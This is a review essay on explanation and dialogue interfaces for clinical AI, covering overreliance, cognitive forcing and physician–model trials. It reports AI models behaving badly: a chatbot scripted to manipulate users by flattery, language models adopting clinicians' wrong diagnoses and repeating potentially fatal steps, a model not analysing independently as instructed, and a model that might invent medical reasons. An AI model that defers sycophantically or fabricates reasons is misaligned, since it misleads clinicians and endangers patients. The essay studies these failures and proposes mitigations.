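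The best-known test of such interfaces is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which analysed the answers of 199 lay people in the United States. Participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each meal, had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and gave the reduction in carbohydrate and the similarity of flavour as its reasons.

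Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others faced cognitive forcing, meaning they had to wait 30 seconds, click a button, or make their own choice first and then revise it if they wished. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people working without AI identified the right one in 49% of their answers, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately and 27% for those who faced cognitive forcing. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy.

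Forcing also lowered overreliance on the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. But across all the meals, people identified the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%), so they must also have rejected more of the AI's right suggestions. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, and the averages imply that people followed it about 72% of the time when it was right without forcing and 67% with it:

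discernment without forcing ≈ 72 − 64 = 8 points

discernment with forcing ≈ 67 − 48 = 19 points

These estimates are rough because the published averages come from separate statistical models. They suggest that forcing helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones without making them more accurate overall. For the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

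Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies in which cognitive forcing failed to counteract a biased AI. In its own experiment, 150 lay people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattery. People went along with 72% of the steered decisions when they got no warning, and 54% when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. Those who also had to write a reply to the warning showed no detectable improvement over those who got no warning, but with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

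Resisting flattery is a different task from catching a wrong diagnosis, so the order effect that Xu and colleagues found in dermatology is more relevant to clinicians. It supports having them decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

### Reasons without an answer

If people accept recommendations too readily, a designer can leave out the recommendation and show only the reasons. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn more that way. The participants, again lay people, judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre.

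Each participant got three questions about each of eight nutrition concepts, such as avocados being high in fat. The first measured what they already knew, the second sometimes came with help from a simulated AI, and the third came without AI. For someone who improved, the researchers measured learning as

(share right on third questions − share right on first questions) / (1 − share right on first questions)

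This is the fraction of the possible improvement that the person achieved. Someone who rises from 50% to 67% scores 0.34.

In three experiments, Gajos and Mamykina compared a different kind of AI help with a baseline in which people heard only whether their answer was correct:

| Help with the second question | Learning with this help | Learning with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
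| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 |

People gave better answers while they had any of the three kinds of help. Only those given an explanation without a recommendation learned significantly more than the baseline, and a replication with new participants confirmed this. Someone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to look for the avocado and work out which meal to choose. The result fits the finding that medical students learn from explaining cases to themselves.

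Deciding first did not help people learn, although Buçinca and colleagues had found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that deciding first may make people rely more on what they already know, without making them combine it with what the AI offers. If so, a physician who decides first might resist a wrong recommendation but gain little from a good explanation.

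This is hard to apply to medicine. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" is a fact about food that was useful again on the next question, but a bar that gives C-reactive protein 12 points only describes one model's output for one patient. A physician could read a hundred such bars and learn mostly about the model. To get the same benefit, designers would probably have to show medical facts that bear on the case, which is closer to teaching than to explaining a model.

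The simulated AI was also always right. If it had claimed that avocados contain hardly any fat, people who had to reason from that claim might have learned it just as well. The final questions came within minutes of the help, so the experiments can't show how long the learning lasted.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports a related experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do (roughly, "Send the police"), both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged something about the case (roughly, "Risk of violence"), both groups kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

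A flag that doesn't change decisions is ideal when the AI is biased. But if people disregard flags in general, they will also disregard the useful ones, so a hospital would want to know how often a correct flag led clinicians to change a bad decision.

### Arguing for two diagnoses

Researchers at the University of Milano-Bicocca have tried giving clinicians an argument for each of two answers. They call this the Judicial protocol because the clinician decides between the arguments, as a judge would. *How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) summarises a first test in which eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays.

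The clinicians first examined each X-ray and recorded a diagnosis and their confidence. Then they saw two heat maps, one meant to support a fracture diagnosis and the other to oppose it, and could change their minds. They never saw a recommendation. The designers made the maps to persuade, and Fregosi acknowledges that such arguments need not be factual. The design openly abandons faithfulness, since one of the two maps always supports the wrong answer.

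After seeing the maps, the clinicians were at least as accurate as before. The experienced ones improved, although the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045). The less experienced ones became slightly more confident without a significant gain in accuracy. A second look at the X-rays could explain these changes, because no comparison group looked again without the maps. No clinicians saw only one recommendation, so the test also can't show whether giving them two arguments works better than giving them one.

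*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes a larger study that should help with that. Medical students and clinicians work through ten cases adapted from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. For the first five, they get one recommended diagnosis with an explanation. For the other five, they get two diagnoses, each with an argument. One group gets both arguments from the same system, and the other gets them from two systems that disagree. The paper gives no results because data collection was still under way.

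Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that practice or tiredness could affect the comparison, because the two-argument cases always come last. They measure accuracy, confidence and whether participants feel that the decision is their own. That feeling is worth measuring, but clinicians can have it even when their diagnosis is wrong.

Fregosi expects the single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses, with good reason. In the planned design, the recommendation is right in four of the five cases, so a student who knows nothing can get 80% by accepting every recommendation. Two equally persuasive arguments don't indicate which diagnosis is more likely, so the same student would get about 50%.

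Showing two arguments without the model's preference therefore makes most sense where the clinician is a better judge than the model, because the clinician then loses little by not seeing that preference. Where the model is the better judge, its preference is the most useful information the designers have. But showing it might bring back the overreliance they wanted to avoid, as the ranking may have done for the radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues.

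### Evidence for the physician's own hypotheses

Miller goes further in *Explainable AI is dead, long live explainable AI!* (2023). As Fregosi and colleagues describe the proposal, the system should help users evaluate competing hypotheses instead of giving them a recommendation. The user can supply the hypotheses, and the system supplies evidence for and against each.

The physician in Pavia might enter "pneumonia" and "old scar with gout". For pneumonia, the system could list the cloudy lung and the high C-reactive protein as evidence for it, and the normal white cell count as evidence against it. For the scar and the gout, it would have almost nothing to list, so she would see what evidence she still needed to look for.

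This works only if she thinks of gout. A system that waits for her hypotheses can't suggest a diagnosis that hasn't occurred to her, as a recommendation can. If she enters only "pneumonia", she will judge how well the evidence fits one answer, which is the habit that makes people overconfident. Haselager and colleagues have proposed a possible remedy, a "reflection machine" that presents counterarguments to the user's first idea.

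There is very little clinical evidence for Miller's proposal. The closest is the ten-clinician experiment in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, which had favourable results. Lambe and colleagues tested a similar method, guided reflection, on medical students, and it did not help. Those students had no AI to supply the evidence, so any benefit of Miller's design over reflection alone would have to come from what the AI adds. A fair test would compare Miller's design with guided reflection alone.

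### Students who learn with AI

A hospital that trains doctors also needs to know how well they reason once they no longer have the AI. Two recent studies of medical students seem to conflict on whether AI helps or harms their reasoning.

Xin and colleagues surveyed 372 students three times for *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*. The students used AI tools under the supervision of senior clinicians during 12 months of hospital rotations. Students who participated more in AI-assisted diagnosis later reported better AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. The link was weaker for students with little experience of AI.

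*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares the first study with a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues. In the trial, 111 students who had not yet started clinical training were given 25 multiple-choice cases. Some worked without AI, some with correct explanations from a language model, and some with misleading but plausible explanations. The correct explanations did not make students more accurate, and the misleading ones made them clearly less accurate. Students who got misleading explanations also tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong.

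Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain the difference, because an experienced doctor can make students question the AI. They also point out that students on a ward work actively through a case, while those in the trial read a finished explanation. Both ideas are plausible, but neither study tested them. All of Xin's students were supervised, so there was no unsupervised comparison group.

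The studies also measured such different things that they don't really conflict. Xin and colleagues asked students to rate themselves, while Teng and colleagues checked diagnoses. A student could come to see herself as a more critical thinker and still believe a well-written false explanation. Students who already enjoyed questioning things may also have used the AI more, and Xin and colleagues adjusted only for earlier scores, age, gender and grades. The earlier scores predicted later critical thinking very well (standardised coefficients of 0.71 and 0.74 from one survey to the next), which left little change for AI use to explain.

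Another trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, does conflict with Teng's result for correct explanations. Students with a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than both students without one and the model alone, so they must have corrected some of the model's mistakes or kept some right answers of their own. These students could use the model themselves, which may help more than reading a prepared explanation.

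Warning students that the AI can be wrong is easy but may have little effect. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings hardly changed how medical students used feedback that supposedly came from ChatGPT. The students gave this feedback little weight to begin with, so a warning could not reduce its influence much.

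None of these results shows how well a student diagnoses later without AI. The best evidence is still the nutrition quiz by Gajos and Mamykina, which tested lay people after a gap of only a few minutes. A better test would have trainees use different AI designs for several months, then diagnose new patients without the AI. Until someone does this, the claim that thinking first protects clinicians' skills is a reasonable guess.

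### Who makes the effort

Every design meant to make people think more depends on their willingness to do so. Psychologists call the enjoyment of effortful thinking "need for cognition" and measure it with a short questionnaire. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two groups by score and concluded that forcing mostly helped those who like thinking.

Their figures only partly support this. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right decisions from 2% to 11% in the high group. In the low group it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But the gains in finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrate were nearly equal, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. People in the low group, who dislike thinking, seem to have caught the AI's mistake almost as often as the high group but had more trouble choosing a good replacement.

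In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, people who like thinking (those high in "need for cognition") learned more from explanations without recommendations (0.39 against 0.26). Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found no such difference in accuracy or mental effort among 288 people judging loan applications. They suggest that the trait may matter less in more complex tasks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calls need for cognition particularly relevant, but its evidence on AI-supported decisions appears to come from the same nutrition experiments. It is too early to assign clinicians different interfaces based on a questionnaire.

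People may also simply not read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 lay people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then chose again. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that task, 87% missed the instruction or ignored it.

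Participants had little reason to read on, because this task was the easiest in the set and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. In general, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% on their own to 72.3% with the AI, and those who took longest were no more accurate than the rest.

Deciding first helps people notice when they disagree with the AI, but this habit makes them likely to miss mistakes they share with it. If the physician in Pavia has already chosen "Hospital" and the model agrees, she will probably move on, even if both are wrong for the same reason. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people abandoned a choice that the AI had agreed with in fewer than 1% of cases.

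Clinicians do not necessarily pay more attention to an explanation when the AI's advice is unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran and colleagues found no such increase among physicians, even in a fairly realistic simulation of intensive care with a mannequin to examine and a researcher playing the nurse.

### Do clinicians have the time?

An obvious objection to all these designs is that busy doctors don't have time for them. There are few measurements of how long they take, and most come from lay people. In the drop-out experiment, the median time for the final decision was 5.9 seconds, and the mean was 13.2 because a few people took minutes. Compared with no explanation, highlighted data nearly doubled the time, a bar chart roughly tripled it and text quadrupled it. The two clinicians in Pavia who thought aloud spent somewhat longer on each display than these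 lay people did. Fregosi's summary of the spine study gives no times.

Some designs take much less time than others. A physician has to form an opinion about her patient anyway, so deciding before she sees the AI's answer mainly adds the time to enter that opinion. A forced wait adds more. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 1,000 recommendations would take more than eight extra hours.

Suppose that physicians responded as the lay people did in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which nobody has shown, and that the model was right in 800 of the 1,000 cases. Forcing would lower the rate of following wrong recommendations by 16 points and right ones by about five:

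wrong recommendations no longer followed: 200 × 0.16 = 32

right recommendations no longer followed: 800 × 0.05 = 40

With only two possible answers, the physicians would spend eight hours and make eight more mistakes. That could still be worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one. On these rough figures, they would make fewer mistakes if the model's accuracy were below about 76%.

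Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among waiting, clicking a button and deciding first. Their experiment may have been too small to detect one, but a hospital has no evidence-based reason to start with the slowest method. The researchers also suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A system could ask the physician to decide first when the patient resembles others for whom the model has often been wrong, and otherwise show its recommendation immediately.

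## Whether dialogue does what explanation alone does not

The physician in Pavia can't tell the model about the gout, whether she decides before or after she sees "Hospital". Wan and colleagues see this as a basic weakness of explanations. They concluded from their employment-service experiment that showing users a model's reasons isn't enough. They think users need an explanatory dialogue, in which they can question, challenge and inform the system, and the system responds.

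### Four conditions for an exchange

The best argument for this claim is that the clinician and the model each have information the other lacks, while an explanation carries information only from the model to the clinician. Even a completely faithful explanation can't add the man's swollen toe to the model's inputs. It also can't settle a disagreement, because the physician may learn that the model gave C-reactive protein 12 points and think that is too many, but she can't find out why or do anything about it. If this argument is right, some mistakes will remain however much explanations improve.

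Wan and colleagues name four conditions that an exchange should meet. For the man in Pavia, they might work like this:

- Understanding means that the physician learns where the model's view comes from. The system could tell her that its developers used records of COVID-19 patients, and that those with high C-reactive protein were often admitted. Her own doubts about the test may come from patients with other diseases, in which case she and the model could both be right.
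- Reciprocity means that the system gets her view. She enters that the man has gout and that she thinks it explains the blood value.
- Negotiability means that the two sides can compare arguments and evidence. The system could answer that gout doesn't explain the cloudy lung, and she could reply that the lung looked the same on a film from six years ago.
- A shared reality means that someone checks both views against what happened. If she sends him home and he is well two weeks later, she and the developers both hear about it. The employment counsellors got no such feedback on their assessments.

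The last condition is hard to meet, because if she admits him and he recovers, nobody learns whether he would also have recovered at home.

The model in Pavia has no input for gout, which is a technical obstacle to reciprocity. The clinician could enter a normal C-reactive protein to see what the model would recommend, but the model has learned nothing about gout. She could describe the gout to a language model, which accepts any sentence, but a false sentence may change its answer as easily as a true one.

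The employment-service experiment could not test the effect of dialogue, because no group could question the model or tell it anything. Its results are a reason to try dialogue, but at least as good a reason to leave out the explanation, since counsellors without an explanation made more accurate assessments than those with one.

### How people justify a judgement in conversation

In a doctoral thesis from Gothenburg, *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) studied how medical experts explain their judgements in clinical settings without AI, and how lay people explain theirs in an experiment with AI-assisted personality assessments. Berman then rewrote the conversations as if one of the speakers were an AI system, to find out what such a system would need to be able to do.

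People often explain a judgement by arguing for it, and often leave out part of the argument. A colleague who says of a patient with pneumonia, "I'd admit him, he's 74," gives a fact about the patient and leaves the listener to supply the general rule that pneumonia is more dangerous in old people. The listener can accept the argument, ask for the rule, or dispute either the fact or the rule.

Berman developed a way to produce these shortened arguments from generalised linear models, which are based on a weighted sum of the inputs. In a simple model, a higher age always raises the output or always lowers it, so if the system says "because he's 74", the rule the listener fills in is true of the model. In a more complicated model, age might raise the output for one patient and lower it for another, and the same words could mislead. Orthopaedic surgeons at a design workshop found the explanations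 informative and could interpret them correctly, though a workshop can't show whether the explanations would improve their decisions.

A system that explained itself as people do would also need to combine several reasons, link one inference to the next, and mention evidence against its own conclusion. It would have to flag questions that rest on false assumptions and indicate when it has no answer. If the physician asked why the model had ignored the man's gout, the right reply would be that the model has no input for gout. A language model might make up a medical reason instead.

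Berman built a formal framework that covers many of these abilities, but left its evaluation to future work. One limitation Berman lists is that the framework does not cover the backing for general rules, such as why age should raise the risk at all. Such backing is close to the first thing Wan and colleagues want a system to provide. The Swedish employment service's AI tool, Berman's opening example, only lists ten factors behind each assessment, without indicating how they contributed.

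### Is the doctor trying to understand?

In *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024) question whether the purpose of an explanatory dialogue is understanding. They start from a model by the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which one person understands something that puzzles another, and the dialogue succeeds when the puzzled person comes to understand it too.

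Their example is a 32-year-old woman with dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. The doctor asks what explains the symptoms, and the AI answers autoimmune haemolytic anaemia, in which the immune system destroys red blood cells. The doctor suspects acute leukaemia and asks why anaemia is the better answer. The AI replies that leukaemia would not explain the absence of immature cells in her blood or the presence of an antibody that reacts with red cells in general.

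With her second question, the doctor starts asking for reasons to believe the diagnosis. Bodlović and colleagues think this is what she usually wants. On the account they use, someone who understands an inference can also draw the right conclusion in similar cases. But the doctor has to treat this woman, and has little use for what the AI would have concluded about a man of the same age. They add that people can gain a kind of understanding from a false theory. They conclude that the main goal is to diagnose the actual patient accurately, and that understanding matters when it helps the doctor do that.

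This is a good reason to judge dialogue by its effect on decisions. The example also shows why the AI gave its diagnosis rather than the one the doctor had in mind, which the usual lists and heat maps leave out. Bodlović and colleagues point out that when the two diagnoses conflict, she needs to know whether the AI used her evidence. Otherwise she can't tell whether to doubt her own diagnosis or the AI's. The physician in Pavia could settle that by asking whether the model had used the old X-ray.

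The argument is less convincing for a doctor who uses the same system every day. She will eventually see a patient like the 32-year-old man, and if she already understands that the system has no information about old scars, she may catch its mistake.

### Asking questions about a loan

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the cleanest comparison of a conversation with a static display, though its participants were lay people assessing loan applicants. The 306 participants judged whether each applicant was creditworthy from 11 facts, such as income and credit history, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their decision.

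Some participants could explore the prediction on a dashboard, and others through a conversation. The system used five explanation methods, each for a different kind of question: which facts had mattered most, how a given fact affected creditworthiness in general, what smallest change would reverse the prediction, what would happen with other values, and which steps had led to the prediction. In another version, language-model agents let people type questions in their own words and turned the results into fluent replies.

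In a study by He and colleagues, people who used a conversational interface understood the AI better and trusted it more than people who used a dashboard, although the researchers call these improvements limited in their introduction. Both groups relied too much on the AI, and the language-model version of the conversation made overreliance worse. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. A person who gets smooth answers to several questions may feel that she has examined the system, although she hasn't learned from them whether the prediction was right.

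Because the AI and the explanation methods were the same, this experiment separated the effect of the conversational interface from the effect of a better model, at least for the version without language-model agents. But it tested only a small part of what Wan and colleagues propose. Participants could question the system and try out other values, but they couldn't tell it anything new, because the applicant was described only by 11 facts that the model already had. A physician who asks about the bars on a display without examining the patient is in much the same position. The experiment is decent evidence that being able to ask questions doesn't protect people from wrong answers, but it doesn't show what happens when the user knows something the model doesn't.

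### Correcting what the model detected

A more limited kind of two-way exchange lets the user correct the model's findings. A concept bottleneck model first estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether an image shows each of several signs that people have named in advance. It then computes its answer from those estimates alone. If the user changes an estimate, the model recalculates its answer.

For the harmless mole with the ink line, a simplified model might compute

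score = −1 + 3 × (thick lines) + 1 × (irregular edge)

and convert the score to a probability of melanoma with 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Suppose it mistakes the ink for thick lines and estimates 0.9 for the lines and 0.6 for the edge. The score is 2.3, and the probability is 91%. The dermatologist sees that there are no thick lines and sets that estimate to zero. The score drops to −0.4, and the probability to 40%.

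Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave such a model to 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology, including consultants and trainees. Each diagnosed ten images of melanomas or harmless growths called seborrhoeic keratoses. The model used 22 signs, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about seven of the ten images. All 12 clinicians could correct it with sliders, and half also saw heat maps.

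Seven of the twelve clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes. About half looked like corrections of errors, and the rest more like attempts to see how the model would react. Only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0% (p = 0.46). With groups this small, the study could have missed even a large benefit.

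The corrections generally made the list of signs more accurate, but they did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues think this is because the model weighted the signs differently from the clinicians. If thick lines had a weight of 0.3 instead of 3 in the simplified formula, and the model had started from the same 91%, the dermatologist's correction would have lowered the probability only to 88%. She can tell such a model that a sign is absent, but she can't dispute how much the sign should count, which is the kind of objection the employment counsellors raised about a degree.

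On images where clinicians made changes, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 82% on the other images. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that making corrections brings clinicians' trust closer to the model's accuracy, which was 70%. But someone who agreed with a random 70% of the model's diagnoses would match that figure without being able to tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Clinicians may also have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

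Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards. Some had sliders for correcting the model, no heat maps, and a version of the model that often misread cards. In this group, players who made corrections chose the right move 84% of the time, compared with 76% for players who didn't. Players chose whether to use the sliders, so the better players may have used them more. Across the whole experiment, corrections did not significantly improve accuracy. Players could also see their score rise and fall, which is a weak form of the feedback that Wan and colleagues want, since a good move can still lose the hand.

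### Physicians who can answer back

Chat models allow a fuller exchange, but early results with physicians were disappointing. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, physicians who could use a language model performed significantly worse on diagnostic cases than the model alone. One proposed reason was that the physicians had little skill or practice in writing prompts.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, customised GPT-4 to analyse a case independently, then write a synthesis that showed where its assessment and the physician's agreed and differed, criticised both, and invited discussion. Seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know who had written an answer scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next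 steps.

Physicians were randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In one, they could use the AI from the start. In the other, they first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and revised their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before they used the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after using the AI | 82% |
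| Physicians who used the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI alone. The two AI procedures did not differ significantly, and neither group did better than the AI.

The trial can't show how much the dialogue contributed, because no group saw GPT-4's answers without being able to discuss them. The gain may have come mostly from access to a system that outperformed the physicians on these cases. The physicians who answered first also got a second look at each case, which might have improved their answers anyway. Of the 43 physicians in that group, 14 wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed an answer after reading its output, which suggests that conversation wasn't essential.

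The results for management decisions are similar. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the score of physicians who had answered first rose by 14.9% after they used the AI, going up in 52 cases and down in 12. Physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9% higher on this part than those who had answered first (p = 0.026). In the skin-image experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who saw the AI's output first did worse when the AI was wrong. Here the AI was usually good, so the two results need not conflict. The scores don't separate the cases in which the AI was wrong, so we can't tell from them whether discussion helped physicians notice its errors.

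The cases also gave the physicians little to contribute, because the AI had already received everything known about the patient. To find out whether dialogue itself helps, researchers would have to show two groups the same AI answers with the same reasons and allow only one group to reply. In some cases, the physicians should know a relevant fact that the AI lacks, such as the gout. In others, they should start with a mistaken belief, because an AI that accepts physicians' corrections can also accept their mistakes.

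### A second opinion that repeats the first

Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. But the AI had access to both, and during the trial the researchers noticed signs that its analysis drew on those answers.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how seeing a clinician's answers changed the AI's answers, using simulations with GPT-4o, a related model, and data from the trial. When GPT-4o saw only the case, at least three of its possible diagnoses matched the clinician's in 8.3% of simulations. When it also saw the clinician's answers, this rose to 79.4%. For next steps, the figure rose from 12.6% to 75.2%.

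A physician who takes such agreement for a second opinion will become too confident. Suppose she thinks the man in Pavia has a 60% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that an independent system names pneumonia first for 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. If it agrees with her, the odds should rise fourfold:

1.5 × (0.8 / 0.2) = 6, or a probability of about 86%

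Now suppose the system simply repeats her diagnosis half the time and analyses the case independently the other half. It will name pneumonia for 90% of patients who have it (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% of those who don't (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), which gives

1.5 × (0.9 / 0.6) = 2.25, or about 69%

If the system always repeats her diagnosis, the probability should stay at 60%. All three systems would show her the same answer, so she couldn't tell which kind she was using.

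### Right and wrong clinicians

In their main experiments, Lopez and colleagues used 61 published cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight language models. Some versions differed only in how much reasoning they generated before answering. The experiments simulated clinicians, using prepared text in place of a real physician's input.

When the text included an expert's list of possible diagnoses, the models included the right diagnosis on their own lists an average of 20.4 percentage points more often. The expert's list always contained the right diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it. When the text came from a clinician who had missed the right diagnosis, the models included it an average of 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often, while the versions of Gemini 3 Pro showed almost no decline.

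Expert raters thought some of the misguided clinicians' next steps could lead to death. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

The researchers also tested what happened in an argument. After a model had chosen a diagnosis, the simulated clinician argued either for the right one or for a plausible wrong one. Ideally, a model would change its answer only when the clinician was right. The last column gives the difference, which is the model's discernment about the clinician:

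| Model | Accepted a right correction | Accepted a wrong correction | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, least reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 41 points |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20 points |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning version | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5 points |

The two rates come from different cases, because a model could accept a right correction only where it had started out wrong, and those cases were probably harder. Still, they are enough to estimate how a disagreement would end. Let *c* be how often the clinician is right when the two disagree, and suppose that otherwise the model is right. If the model accepts right corrections at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, then

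share of disagreements in which the model ends up right = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*)

| | Clinician right in 80% | Clinician right in 50% | Clinician right in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-5, least reasoning | 80% | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 40% | 60% | 80% |

In the experiment, GPT-4o ended up about as accurate as the clinician because it nearly always adopted her view, so arguing with it only gave the impression that she had convinced it. GPT-5 with the most reasoning mostly repeated its first answer, which would be useful to a trainee who is usually wrong when they disagree with it, but tiresome for a specialist who is usually right. Only GPT-5 with the least reasoning changed its answer selectively enough to be of some use to both. Newer models may behave differently, and the experiment doesn't show how real physicians would react when a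 model contradicts or agrees with them.

Reasons also affected the models, though not all in the same way. GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting accepted a wrong diagnosis in 16.5% of cases when the clinician simply asserted it, and in 45.7% when she gave reasons that fitted the case. Reasons had a similar effect on the medical students who read GPT-4o's arguments for the wrong drug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, accepting 73.9% of wrong diagnoses when they were simply asserted and 42.9% when they came with reasons. A physician therefore can't assume that giving reasons will make a model either more or less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

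### Earlier estimates as anchors

A model's answer can also shift because of a number that appeared earlier in the conversation. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had models use intensive-care records to estimate each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the patient's current data the same and changed only the earlier estimate supplied to the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by an average of 26.2 percentage points.

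Extra text alone does not explain the effect. Repeating information the model already had changed its estimates by less than one point on average, while signs of worse breathing raised them by 16 to 45 points, depending on how strong the signs were. The model responded to evidence, but the earlier number also affected its estimates. In real sequences of records, including the model's previous assessment made its next prediction less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%.

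These results come mainly from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that ranked patients by risk only slightly better than chance (0.545, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A model with better grounds for its estimate might be less easily swayed. The earlier estimates were also presented as the model's own, not a clinician's, but a physician who types "I'd put his risk at about 20%" gives the model the same kind of number.

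### Keeping the two opinions apart

Lopez and colleagues tested simple ways to reduce the harm that a clinician's wrong input does to a model's answers. Stating that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning restored most or all of the accuracy that three models had lost to wrong input, and kept the benefit of right input. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. They also ran the same case many times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This lowered the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3% on average, while keeping about 73% of the helpful ones.

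For models that readily switch to the user's answer, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer before the clinician enters her own. Clinicians can still decide before they see the AI's answer, as the evidence from dermatology suggests they should, if the system produces its answer from the case alone, stores it, and shows it only after the clinician has entered hers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before consulting the AI pasted in the case and their answers together, so the AI's independence depended on an instruction that it didn't reliably follow. Sending the case alone first would have made the AI's first answer independent of the physician's and taken almost no extra time.

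Storing the first answer doesn't prevent problems in the discussion that follows. Zeng and Zhang found that prompting the model to consider the evidence first did not make its revisions reliable. They had more success with a rule that accepted a revision only if objective measurements of the patient's breathing supported it, but this rule accepted fewer revisions.

In Pavia, a similar rule would let the system lower its 78% when the physician enters the old film or a laboratory test that confirms gout, but not when she writes only that she disagrees. It would also exclude an experienced doctor's impression that the man looks well, which may be real evidence even though she can't measure it. A compromise would be to let her enter the impression but keep the original 78% on the screen, with a list of what has changed the estimate since. If it had fallen to 41%, she could see whether the gout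 or only her opinion had lowered it.
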